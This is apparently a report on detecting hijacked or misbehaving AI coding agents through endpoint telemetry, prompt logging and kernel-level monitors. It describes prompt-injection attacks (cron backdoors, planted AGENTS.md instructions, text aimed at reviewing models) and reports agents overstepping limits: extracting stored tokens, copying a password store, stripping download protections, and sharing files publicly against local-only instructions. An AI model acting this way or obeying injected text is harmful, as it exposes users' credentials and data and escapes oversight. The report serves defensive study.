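A tenfold rise in the false-alarm rate makes an alarm much less trustworthy. Cutting the catch rate from 99% to 70% lets more attacks through but only slightly changes how far an analyst can trust an alarm. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare attacks are.

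Axelsson's example was a small site with a few dozen computers, which produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. Axelsson doubted that people would tolerate even half the alarms being false. Nobody had studied this in security analysts, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the alarms by that point.

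Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly. Agents make it worse because they run more harmless commands and a larger share of those commands looks like attacks. If the invented company's agents ran ten times as many commands, with the same four attacks, and the false-alarm rate rose from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the share of alarms that are real would fall from about half to about 1%.

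Real figures are closer to the bottom of the table. About one in 5,000 of the AI-related alerts that Fishbein reviewed was a real attack. Among the rules that fired most often on AI activity, most had between 77% and 99% harmless alerts. The exception was a rule that often fired on agents running without permission prompts, and only 37% of its alerts were harmless. These figures are shares of alerts, so they aren't false-alarm rates in Axelsson's sense either.

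So far, though, software has handled most of the alerts. Fishbein's employer, Intezer, sells automated alert triage. Its system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without showing them to anyone and sent 5.4%, about 4,000 alerts across many companies, to an analyst.

Sophos achieves a similar reduction across all activity, not just that of agents. In one two-week period, several layers of filtering cut 11.8 trillion events down to 81,573 serious alerts, or fewer than four a day for each organisation. Some layers look for suspicious events that occur together, so a rule with a fairly high false-alarm rate can still be useful as one clue among several. But harmless agents may weaken this method too, because they can produce several clues at once. For example, Codex set off two different download rules while trying to install Python.

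### Exempting agents or keeping the rules

The easiest way to get rid of these alarms is to exempt known agents. In the invented example, this would remove all 40 false alarms a day, but also the four real ones. A hijacked agent is still the same program with the same name and signature, so the exemption covers whatever an attacker gets it to do.

The forum post *FP* (short for "false positive") shows how a customer of the security company Rapid7 wrote an exemption after a false alarm. Claude Code had run a command containing "python*" to find installed copies of Python, and a high-priority rule flagged the asterisk as an attempt to disguise the command. The customer exempted any command line containing "claude-pwd-ps-", which is part of the name of a temporary file that Claude Code uses whenever it runs PowerShell. The customer described the exemption as "zero-risk" so far.

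But an attacker could add the same text to any PowerShell command and this rule would ignore it. The customer considered also requiring that Claude Code had started the command, which would have stopped most outsiders, but a hijacked Claude Code would still pass both tests. The damage is limited because the exemption applies to only one rule.

Attackers have benefited from broader exemptions before. According to Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021), they exploited a flaw in VSA, a Kaseya product that IT companies use to manage their customers' computers, to send out ransomware as an update. Kaseya required customers to exclude VSA's working folders from malware scanning, so the program that installed the ransomware ran there unchecked. The ransomware then ran inside an old but genuine copy of Microsoft's antivirus program. Sophos says its ransomware protection, which looks for the encryption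 of files and ignores folder exclusions, would still have blocked it. Sophos is describing its own product, but it makes sense that a rule that detects file encryption can still work when an exemption has switched off the scanning that might have caught the installer.

Keeping every rule as it is also causes problems. When a rule blocks Codex from installing Python, the programmer has to stop and install it or ask the security team for an exception. The analysts get another false alarm and may take the next one less seriously. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should break in during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent on a busy programmer's laptop gets much the same advantage.

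Elastic (2026), another security company, has gone further. One of its rules marks most of its sensor's existing alerts as critical if an AI tool started the process, since the tool may have followed injected instructions or loaded a malicious skill. This ensures that someone looks at a hijacked agent, but if most AI-related alerts are as harmless as those in Fishbein's data, it also puts a lot of ordinary programming at the top of the analysts' queue. Fishbein recommends nearly the opposite, starting with tuning the old rules that fire at high severity on routine agent work.

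Exempting particular actions is a better compromise than exempting whole agents. At one of the companies Fishbein reviewed, a single rule produced 55% of all the alerts with a "critical" verdict. A coding agent was using a Windows file-unpacking tool to set up a command shell, and the rule misclassified this as an attacker copying tools between machines. If 30 of the 40 daily false alarms in the invented example came from one such command, exempting that command alone would cut the analysts' load to about 14 alarms a day, 28% of them real. The exemption would give a hijacked agent only one more command it could run without raising an alarm.

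Sophos has already done something like this with a rule more than five years old. The rule detects an unusual way of formatting text in PowerShell that attackers used to disguise their commands. Agents now write PowerShell in a similar style, so Sophos has narrowed the rule. The change reduces protection only slightly, because the formatting itself is harmless.

Credentials are different because reading them is often harmful in itself. The Hacker News also argues that an agent shouldn't get blanket access to stored passwords just because it runs under a trusted user's account. In a case Elastic reviewed, endpoint controls blocked a Cursor session that was trying to extract access tokens from a Mac's password store.

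Companies can make such a rule easier to keep by giving agents less reason to set it off. Sophos recommends that a separate process hold the credentials. When the agent needs an outside service, that process uses the right credential to make the request and returns only the result, so the agent never sees the credential. The agent would then seldom have a legitimate reason to open the password store, so an alarm would be much more likely to be real.

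## Investigating one Claude Code session on a Mac

Sophos could usually guess what an agent had been trying to do, such as install Python. But in a case from July 2026, researchers at Elastic reconstructed much of what Claude Code did on a programmer's Mac and still couldn't tell whether it was helping the programmer or an intruder.

### Four days of alerts

The first alerts came on July 20, when Elastic's sensor flagged the VPN programs Pritunl and WireGuard as malicious files. Such alerts are often false alarms, because companies and intruders both use VPN software.

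On July 21 a shell ran a Python script from the Mac's temporary folder, and the script contacted an analytics service. This triggered a rule for suspicious Python scripts, although the script seemed to be requesting data rather than sending it out. The same day, a basic file utility wrote to the notes that Claude Code keeps about a project. An attacker could plant lasting instructions there, but agents also update these notes themselves. On July 22 alerts about AI tools starting other programs jumped, though AI tools often do this harmlessly.

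On July 23, two separate hunts led to the same Mac. The first started from an internet domain that a program running under Claude Code had contacted. The domain had a bad reputation on VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts on files and websites. The second started from a group of related alerts, including one about an AI tool installing something that would survive a restart. The researchers combined the two hunts and reconstructed the session.

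### What happened on July 23

Claude Code was running with an option for skipping permission prompts and did most of its work through shells.

One shell kept requesting the login page at a temporary public address until it got a response. It then sent a user name and password and requested a summary of figures labelled "spend". A similar request went to another address for "spend" and "ads". The addresses came from localhost.run and Cloudflare Quick Tunnels, free services that give a program on someone's computer a public web address.

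These services get past a laptop's firewall, which normally blocks incoming connections but usually allows outgoing ones. A tunnel program on the laptop opens a connection to the tunnel company, which sends visitors' requests back through it. The session started Cloudflare's tunnel program, which made a service running on the Mac reachable from the internet. The sensor also flagged a copy of ngrok, another tunnel program, in the project folder.

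The session then installed several startup items, which macOS calls LaunchAgents, a term unrelated to AI. Judging by their names, they ran one application's server, its tunnels and a "watchdog" that checked both every 60 seconds. They could restore the connection after the programmer logged out or restarted the Mac.

### The alarms that fired

| Activity | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Logging in through the localhost.run address | Connection to a suspicious top-level domain |
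| Starting the Cloudflare tunnel | Connection to a suspicious web service |
| Having a copy of ngrok in the project folder | Malicious file |
| Installing the startup items | Persistence through an AI tool |
| Checking which related programs were running | Process discovery |
| Starting other programs | Program started by an AI tool |

Each rule covered one kind of event. For example, the login alarm was about the address the shell sent a password to, not the password itself. The rule in the last row fires on routine programming commands, so Elastic treats it as background for other alarms. On this Mac it also fired on a command that printed an access token from the password store. Claude Code normally reads its own login this way, although it looks like theft.

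Elastic's rule that marks alerts from AI tools as critical does combine alerts. The current version requires at least two different detections under the same agent. But each time it runs, it looks back only nine minutes, so it couldn't have connected this session to the alerts of the previous three days. It also counts only the sensor's own alerts, not the persistence alarm. With these limits, it might not have fired on the session at all.

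Confirmed attacks can be just as hard to capture in one rule. Elastic Security Labs' *AI Security* summarises an intrusion in which an AI attack system spent 16 days in four Amazon cloud accounts. Six detection rules each caught only part of it.

### A private dashboard or an intrusion

The innocent explanation is that the programmer had a dashboard of advertising costs on the Mac and wanted to use it from elsewhere, so Claude Code published it, logged in to check that it worked and set it to restart automatically. The requests for "spend" and "ads" fit this, and so do the startup items, which all carried the same application's name. Claude Code also looked for related programs, apparently to see whether they were still running, and not for security software to disable. The Python script from July 21 fits too, since it requested analytics data and its name, mcp_clean_landers, may refer to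 the landing pages that adverts lead to.

The other explanation is that an intruder used Claude Code to open a way into the Mac, either directly or through instructions hidden in something Claude Code read. The session sent a password to a throwaway address on a free service and kept trying that address until it got an answer, much as malware checks in with its controller. It also set up a lasting route past the firewall, on a machine where tunnel and VPN software had been appearing for days.

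Some of the most alarming details are weak evidence. Many programmers write in Russian, so a Russian word for "check" in the shell's status messages does little to suggest a foreign attacker. The domain's bad reputation is also weak evidence, because everyone who uses localhost.run's free service shares that domain and other people's abuse affects its reputation.

The innocent explanation seems more likely, because an intruder who already controlled the Mac would have had little reason to log in to its dashboard through a public address. This assumes that the address led back to the same Mac, but the session could have been logging in to someone else's service. One startup item had "lhr" in its name, after localhost.run's domain lhr.life, which suggests that the Mac ran that tunnel itself. The sensor hadn't captured the options that the Cloudflare tunnel program started with, so Elastic had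 to reconstruct a typical command.

It is also possible that the dashboard was the programmer's own, but hidden instructions told Claude Code to publish it. The files, programs and connections could then look exactly the same as if the programmer had asked for the tunnel.

### Finding out who asked

The process tree shows that the shells came from Claude Code, but not whose instructions Claude Code was following. Elastic's findings came from endpoint telemetry, which doesn't include the user's request, the approvals or the session transcript, any of which might have helped identify the source of the instructions.

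The most obvious thing to check is the programmer's request. The tunnel would make sense if the programmer had typed "let me open my dashboard from my phone", but it would point to prompt injection if the request was to summarise a web page. Claude Code can send a record of each prompt to the company's security team, but Niemi notes in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that companies have to turn this on, and that the record leaves out the prompt's text unless they turn that on too. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also logs a prompt when it starts a turn on its own, so a logged prompt doesn't prove that a person typed anything.

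Claude Code can also record whether a person approved an action or the software allowed it automatically. If the programmer clicked "yes" before the startup items were added, they had a chance to see what was happening. If permission prompts were off, the record would mostly show automatic approvals. Claude Code also logs changes to the permission mode during a session, including whether someone used the keyboard shortcut, which could help show who switched the prompts off.

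The transcript is probably the most useful of the three, because it includes what the agent read as well as what the user asked. Any instructions planted in a web page or project file that the agent read should appear in it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores transcripts on the user's machine as plain text and deletes them after 30 days by default. Users can turn them off or delete a project's transcripts with one command. Only the operating system's file permissions protect them, so an intruder using the programmer's account could presumably alter the transcripts. An investigator should therefore copy the transcript early, and store the copy securely because it may contain passwords the agent came across.

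Some companies deliberately don't collect all of this. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company logs Cursor's activity on its employees' machines. The log includes commands and file paths but leaves out prompts and the model's responses, partly so that the company could assure engineers that nobody was reading their conversations. A log like this would have included the July session's commands, but not the reason for them.

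Even a full record identifies an account, not necessarily a person, so the actions of someone who had stolen the programmer's login would appear under the programmer's name.

An analyst at the same company can also ask the programmer. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, a guide to a different alarm, tells analysts to check whether the activity is expected for that user. The programmer's answer may be incomplete, because someone who asked for a dashboard they could open on their phone may not know that the agent created a tunnel that restarts itself.

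### Acting before the intent is clear

Elastic advises continuing to treat tunnels, startup items and logins like these as serious, even when a trusted agent started them. The published dashboard is a security problem regardless of who asked for it. Anyone who finds the address can try to log in, and anyone with access to the telemetry can read the password in the recorded command line. The company can close the tunnel, remove the startup items and change the password without first finding out who asked for them. After an AI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Elastic Security Labs' *Detection Engineering* (2026) similarly recommended rules that detect harmful outcomes over trust in a whole tool.

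A domain's bad reputation can still help when it is tied to one specific campaign, but it is much weaker evidence when many unrelated people share the domain. The security company Field Effect investigated a real infection on a Mac where a Cursor agent had run all the malicious commands. The first sign was a suspicious series of commands to download and run a file. The download site had already appeared in reports of a campaign that used fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code, and the file was AMOS Stealer, a password-stealing program.

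Elastic also recommends looking at the whole session before judging any one event. Repeated requests to a login page look like malware on their own, but more like a test of a local service if the same session has just published one. Analysts can't rebuild every session in this much detail, given how many agent alerts are false. Elastic suggests using alerts about agents starting programs mainly for context until a password, a tunnel or a startup item turns up.

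If the evidence still supports both explanations, Elastic advises writing both down. If an analyst closes the case as a false alarm, someone may exempt the same activity in future, and if the analyst calls it an intrusion, the company may spend days looking for an attacker who doesn't exist. The case is easier to reopen if the same startup items appear on another machine when the analyst has noted that the company removed an exposed dashboard but never found out who had asked for it.

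### Attempts to read stored passwords and run unsigned software

Elastic also reviewed shorter cases on other machines. In one, Claude Code, running without permission prompts, downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection. It tried to re-sign the program and to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files so it can check them. It also tested whether it could use a file that the shell reads whenever it starts, which would be another way to survive a restart. Malware does all of this, though programmers sometimes remove the mark or re-sign a program to run their own unsigned software.

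Another was the Cursor session that endpoint controls blocked. Cursor had tried to decrypt a Mac's password store and filter it for access tokens to Linear, a project-tracking service, and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving agents access to outside services. An agent trying to repair a broken connection to Linear might search for these tokens, and so might a thief seeking access to the company's project records.

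The controls could block Cursor without establishing which explanation was correct. If the programmer only wanted to fix the connection, they could sign in to Linear again, which would probably take a few minutes. If an attacker had hijacked the agent, the block stopped that attempt to steal the tokens. But it didn't remove whatever had led Cursor to try, and the agent might look for the same tokens elsewhere, such as in a settings file, so the security team would still have a good reason to read the transcript.

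## Linking system events to the prompts behind them

Suppose a coding agent adds a line to a Linux computer's crontab, the file that lists jobs to run at set times, that copies the project folder to another computer every night. If the programmer asked for a nightly backup, the agent has done its job. If the programmer only asked for a summary of a web page, the agent may be following instructions hidden in the page to steal the company's code. A sensor records the same file write in both cases.

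This is the semantic gap, and it is why Elastic couldn't tell whom Claude Code was helping on the programmer's Mac. An agent's own log has the opposite weakness, because it records what the agent asked for but not everything that followed. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The log shows the command that started the script, but not the files the script read or the computer it contacted.

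Several research groups have tried to link records of system events to records of prompts, so that an investigator can trace a suspicious event to the prompt that led to it.

### How AgentSight works

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Linux monitoring tool that works from outside the agent and needs no changes to its code. The tool collects the agent's conversation with its model and the system events the agent causes.

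The agent program encrypts everything it sends to the model's servers, so a recording of the network traffic would be unreadable. But the program has to pass each message as plain text to an encryption library such as OpenSSL, and the library returns each reply decrypted. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the two library functions that handle these steps and copies the plain text from them. Replies arrive in fragments, so AgentSight also has to reassemble them.

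AgentSight collects system events from the agent's process and all its descendants. It records the programs these processes run, the files they open and the connections they make. A filter in the kernel discards events from all other processes, which greatly reduces the amount of data.

AgentSight then joins the two streams by process ancestry, time and matching text. For example, suppose the model replies with a request to run "cat settings.yaml", which prints the file, and 200 milliseconds later a shell opens settings.yaml. AgentSight links the reply to the file opening because the shell descends from the agent, it opened the file within AgentSight's window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and the reply contains the file's name.

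These signals together seem insufficient to establish the cause definitively, although Zheng and colleagues say they do. A test suite can run for minutes, so most of its events fall outside the window, and a script can open files that the model's reply never named. Ancestry would still link the event to the agent, but not to a specific reply. When several agents work at once, two replies may also arrive within the same half second.

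Finally, AgentSight writes the joined events into a log and prompts a second AI model to review the log as a security analyst would. This model returns a written explanation and a confidence score. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can in principle detect actions that make no sense for the task.

### One prompt injection and three timed tasks

The researchers tested attack detection with a single prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The instructions told the agent to read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as if this were a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The reviewing model flagged the actions, with high confidence, as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

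This was a fairly easy case, since building a C project doesn't require sending a list of accounts to an outside party. The other two case studies involved wasted effort rather than attacks. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and in the other, six agents delayed each other by locking files. Zheng and colleagues don't report detection or false-alarm rates.

The AgentSight paper also reports how much the tool slowed Claude Code down on three programming tasks, each run three times with it and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project. The slowdown seems small, but three runs are too few to measure it well, because the 4.9% was only 1.1 seconds and a model's response time can easily vary by more than that.

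### A task that runs an hour later

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that AgentSight's design can't follow. An attacker gets an agent to write a script that gives the attacker a remote shell, and to add a crontab line that runs the script every hour. The agent then exits. An hour later cron, the system's scheduler, reads the crontab and starts a shell, which runs the script and connects to the attacker.

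AgentSight would record the agent writing both files. But the later shell descends from cron, not from the agent, so AgentSight would discard its events. Even if it kept them, the hour's delay would put them far outside the half-second window. Startup items like those in Elastic's case raise the same problem, because the operating system starts them long after the agent has finished.

Bao and colleagues built a tool called AgentLoupe that attaches a label to whatever the agent touches. In the cron attack, the label would travel like this:

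1. The agent sends a prompt to its model. AgentLoupe recognises the prompt as it passes through the encryption library and gives it a number, which becomes the label of the process that sent it.
2. The agent starts a shell, which inherits the label.
3. The shell writes the script and the crontab line, and AgentLoupe attaches the label to both files.
4. An hour later, cron opens the crontab and picks up the label. The shell that cron starts inherits it, and so does any process that runs the script.
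5. The shell connects to the attacker. The record of that connection has the same label, so an investigator can trace it back to the original prompt.

If labels only spread, nearly everything on the computer would soon be connected to everything else, because agents constantly read files that they or other agents wrote earlier. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label with each independent prompt. Suppose an agent reads a project file written in an earlier session and picks up that session's label. When the user types a new request, AgentLoupe gives the agent a new label and records a link to the old one. An investigator can still follow the link, but the two requests don't merge into one long chain. AgentLoupe also stops older labels from replacing newer ones and labels from crossing directly between sessions, though it records the links.

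This doesn't obviously help with a program like cron, which never sends a prompt to a model. By the rules above, once cron has read the agent's crontab line, other jobs it starts might inherit the label too, even those unrelated to the agent. Users can make labels expire after a set time or exclude particular items, but a short expiry would also miss the delayed attacks that AgentLoupe is meant to catch.

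### Tests of AgentLoupe

Bao and colleagues timed AgentLoupe on three similar tasks, averaging five runs of each, and timed AgentSight on the same machine.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, retested | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The retest used different code, so the two AgentSight columns aren't an exact comparison, but they give a rough idea of how much such figures vary. With label spreading switched off, AgentLoupe made compiling 0.1% faster than no monitoring, which can only be chance. With labels on, compiling took 7.7% longer, so most of AgentLoupe's slowdown on that task comes from the labels.

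Two case studies cover detection. In the cron attack, AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and linked the later connection to the conversation that had produced the script. A reviewing model rated the case threat level 5 with 0.95 confidence.

In the other case, one session added an instruction to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that agents read when they start work in a project. The instruction was to respond to ordinary questions by running a command that printed "hacked". A later session read the file and ran the command when its user made a normal request. The label on the file connected the two sessions, and the reviewing model again gave threat level 5, this time with a confidence of 0.90. This link would be very useful to an investigator, because the later session's user had done nothing wrong and the prompt that caused the trouble was in the earlier session.

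Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe labels something it shouldn't or misses something it should have labelled, and that the risk of too many connections remains. They also haven't run AgentSight on the two attacks. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would fail, and the argument is convincing for the cron case.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, independently developed much the same way of following an agent's effects through files. Agent-Warden slowed the computer by 0.2% to 3.5% in their tests. It marks processes and files as connected to an agent but doesn't record which prompt was responsible. It also deliberately marks too much, so that short-lived helper processes don't break the trail. For example, when a marked process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, even if no data passed between them. An investigator might accept the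 extra marks in exchange for a complete trail, but an automatic alarm based on them would probably fire too often.

### Do both records together catch more attacks?

The case studies can't show how well detection works in general. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, reports the largest test so far. It covers 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, some with attacks and some without. For each session, the researchers kept the system calls, about 3,500 on average, and the agent's own records, which included the prompt, the conversation and the list of available tools. They then trained or prompted ten detectors on the system calls alone, the agent's records alone, and both together.

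The main measure is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen session without a successful attack. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows the average across the ten detectors for three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Agent's records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
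| A retrieved document contains planted text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| The agent or a tool reads credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |

The secret copying never appears in the agent's conversation, so detectors that used only the agent's records did little better than guessing. The planted document, by contrast, changes what the agent writes without causing unusual system calls. For each of the 12 kinds of attack in the study, adding system calls to the agent's records improved the average score.

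Attack types missing from a detector's training data are a harder test. On these, XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, scored 0.703 with the agent's records, 0.750 with system calls and 0.850 with both. Three of the ten detectors did better with system calls alone, including the best one, a small language model that scored 0.922. But that model's input included the network addresses and temporary file names from each session. When King and colleagues masked most of these and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. The attacks sent data to a few address ranges reserved for testing, so the model had probably learned in part to recognise features of the experiment.

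The false-alarm rates are still too high for everyday use. In sessions with tampered tool servers, XGBoost, trained on attacks of the same kinds, caught 92.2% of the successful attacks and flagged 3.8% of the other sessions. At that rate, a company whose agents ran 10,000 sessions a day, one of them an attack, would get about 380 false alarms a day. The default rules of Falco, the open-source detector, fired on every session, because Claude Code normally starts shells and writes hidden temporary files.

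This study supports collecting both records, but it doesn't test AgentSight's way of joining them. The detectors judged each session as a whole. King and colleagues call matching system events to individual tool calls a harder problem and leave it open. Each agent also ran alone in a container, a sealed-off environment, so it was easy to tell which events belonged to it. The study left out agents that run inside code editors or desktop applications, as Cursor does, and agents that run directly on a shared machine.

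### Comparing actions with the request

In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) test an approach closer to the original idea of checking what the agent does against what the user asked for. Their tool, Argus, also copies the agent's messages before encryption. It accepts text as the user's request only if the same text came in through the keyboard, the command line or another approved channel. An instruction in a web page therefore can't pass for a request, even if the agent program presents it to the model as one.

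Argus identifies the files and computers named in the user's request. It lets the agent work freely inside the project folder, but holds risky actions such as sending data out or changing files elsewhere. A held action goes ahead if the request or the company's settings clearly allow it; otherwise a reviewing model decides. Argus also marks any process that reads stored credentials and follows the mark through files and other processes, so an agent can't avoid the check by copying a key into an archive and uploading the archive.

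The researchers tried 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks on an agent running four different models. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
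| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1% of the attacks failed with Argus running, but that includes attacks that the model itself refused to carry out. The GPT-5.1 result also looks slightly too favorable because, judging by the paper's detailed breakdown, it includes 15 attacks on the monitor that the other percentages leave out. Without them, 44% of attacks would have succeeded. Argus raised no false alarms in 43 harmless tasks, but that is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

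Argus did well against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole credentials, but the semantic gap remains when malicious instructions are in ordinary files, search results or web pages. Argus and the model together stopped only 20% to 47% of these attacks for every model except Claude Opus 4.7. Kashyap and colleagues explain that these attacks rely on file reads, searches and web requests, which legitimate work also involves.

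A stricter comparison stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, because users rarely name every step a task requires. Someone who asks an agent to run the tests doesn't list the hundreds of files the tests will read. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a method that turns the user's objective into a plan and checks each tool call against it. On recorded sessions, the method cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged 40% of harmless tasks.

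### Using a second model to review the trace

AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Argus all leave the hardest judgements to a reviewing model. The model itself produced the 0.95 confidence score in the cron case, and nobody has checked how often it is right at that confidence level.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measured a reviewing model's accuracy on agents' own records, without system events. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the recorded actions of older agents on workplace tasks, from 81 runs that had ended in harm and 68 safe ones. When the model reviewed every action, it detected 81.5% of the harmful runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. To save money, the researchers then used rules to choose which actions it reviewed. This cut the model's work by about 70%, and the model detected 72.8% of the harmful runs and flagged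 5.9% of the safe ones.

Some of these detections occurred because the model's own safety filter blocked a record containing harmful content, which the researchers counted as an alarm. Of the 59 harmful runs that the cheaper version detected, 14 counted as detected only for this reason. In one case, the filter blocked a record because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and it stopped doing so when the researchers removed that word. Treating a blocked record as an alarm is sensible, because otherwise an attacker could evade the monitor by adding something offensive. But it also means that harmless work can set off an alarm because of its wording.

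Text in tool outputs can mislead a reviewing model as well as the agent, as Bühler and colleagues warn. Reading a web page helps a reviewer judge whether the page hijacked an agent, but the page may also contain text addressed to the reviewer, such as a claim that the security team has already approved an upload. *ScopeJudge* (2026) describes the trade-off. A reviewer given only fixed instructions and the proposed action reads almost nothing an attacker could have written, while one given the whole conversation has more information but also reads every page and file the agent read.

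Argus gives its reviewing model the user's request and a short record of the action, but not the web pages or files that the agent read. File names and commands can still contain an attacker's words, so Argus shortens them and tells the model to treat any instructions in the record as a sign of an attack. The AgentSight and AgentLoupe papers describe no such precautions, and neither reports a test with text written to manipulate the reviewing model. This is a serious omission, because an attacker who knows that a company uses such a tool would have good reason to try this kind of attack.

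Persuasive text can't stop a fixed rule from raising an alarm. The rules that Bühler and colleagues wrote for system calls caught four of the five kinds of attack they tried, with no false alarms in 50 runs. But rules can't judge purpose, so they would treat the crontab line the same way in both of the cases at the start of this section. It therefore seems best to let the reviewing model raise alarms but not cancel those raised by rules.

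### Cloud models and online services

Most agents use a model that runs on someone else's servers, but the agent program on the endpoint sends the prompts and receives the replies, so a tool like AgentSight can copy both. It can't record the model's internal computation. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning they return, as Bühler and colleagues note, so the copied text may include the agent's actions but not the reasons for them.

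The method also depends on finding the encryption library. Kashyap and colleagues point out that programs using the encryption code built into the Go language, or a common equivalent for Rust, lack the functions these tools attach to. Argus can still get the request from the keyboard or command line, but not the conversation with the model. If the whole agent runs in the cloud, the user's laptop may record little more than a browser connecting to a website.

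Another obstacle is that all the tools in this section were built for Linux. Kashyap and colleagues say that macOS has nothing comparable to the Linux features they need and that the Windows version of eBPF doesn't yet offer them. So none of these tools could have run on the Windows machines in Sophos' data or on the Mac that Elastic investigated.

Harm in an online service is even harder to detect from the endpoint. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in or after September 2026, several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had instructions to use only local files. A fault kept the agents from opening each other's saved files, so they exchanged the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. A sensor could have recorded the connection to that site, and comparing that record with the instructions would have made the violation fairly obvious. But the sensor couldn't have shown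 whether a stranger later downloaded the file.

In that incident the site was unusual, but an agent that deletes customer records through a sales service it uses every day connects to the same address as usual. If the monitor can copy the agent's request before encryption, the copy may show a command to delete record 4417, but not what the record contained or whether the service carried out the command. Agents that work through a browser leave even less evidence. In the recordings that Zhang and colleagues used, each click appeared only as the number of an item on the page, so their rules couldn't identify which button the agent had pressed. To find out what happened, an investigator would need the service's log and would have to match its entries to the prompt by account and time.

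## Checking prompts and tool calls inside the agent

AgentSight has to copy an agent's messages from an encryption library because the agent does not provide them. Some agent developers now give security software easier access through hooks, which are points where the agent program pauses, sends outside software a description of what it is doing and waits for a response. In June 2026, Microsoft began using hooks for runtime protection, a feature of its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint.

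### How Defender checks an agent

Runtime protection inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before the agent program runs it, and each tool's response. Microsoft describes these as quick checks at fixed points rather than continuous monitoring, and says they add minimal delay, but gives no figure.

Take Microsoft's example of the documentation page with a hidden command to send out a file of secrets, which is called .env. With runtime protection on, the checks would go roughly like this:

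1. The programmer asks the agent a question about the project. Defender scans the prompt and finds nothing wrong with it.
2. The model asks to fetch the documentation page. Defender scans this tool call, which is also harmless.
3. The page arrives, and the agent program passes its text to Defender. Defender detects the hidden instructions and blocks the agent from acting on them, so no data leaves the computer.

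If Defender missed the hidden text, it could still scan the call to read .env and the call to send the contents away. Reading the file is weak evidence of an attack, because a coding agent may need it to run the project, but sending the contents away is much more suspicious.

A sensor that records only system events can't do anything like step 3. By the time it recorded a suspicious connection, the secrets might already be being sent out.

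The scans look for prompt injection, so they are less likely to catch a user who asks for something harmful or an agent that oversteps on its own, like the one in Fishbein's data that copied a whole password store.

### Block, audit and disabled modes

Nair (2026) notes in *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* that runtime protection is off by default. A company can set it to audit mode, where Defender reports a suspected injection but lets the action continue, or to block mode, where Defender stops the action. In block mode, the user sees a Windows notification and a message in the agent's terminal that explains what Defender stopped and why.

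In both modes the company's analysts get an alert called "Suspicious AI prompt injection". It includes the agent's name and the process tree, and Defender groups it with related alerts. Microsoft rates the alert from low to critical in block mode and informational in audit mode, so analysts don't have to treat an audit alert as a live attack. The alert connects an agent's behaviour to a suspected injection, which Elastic's researchers couldn't do from system events on the programmer's Mac.

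Microsoft recommends running audit mode on a few machines for one to two weeks, then on more machines, and switching to block mode only once the alerts have proved accurate. Companies can send false alarms to Microsoft for analysis. Sedgewick and colleagues recommended the same gradual rollout for allowlisting. In both cases, the trial period shows how often the software would have interrupted people, but not how many attacks it missed.

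An attacker would want to switch the feature off. Changing the setting requires a command window with administrator rights, and Defender's tamper protection, which also covers its other settings, prevents unauthorised changes.

### Which agents Defender covers

In the June preview, Defender's runtime protection supported only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. In Microsoft's launch announcement, *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) promised support for OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex "soon".

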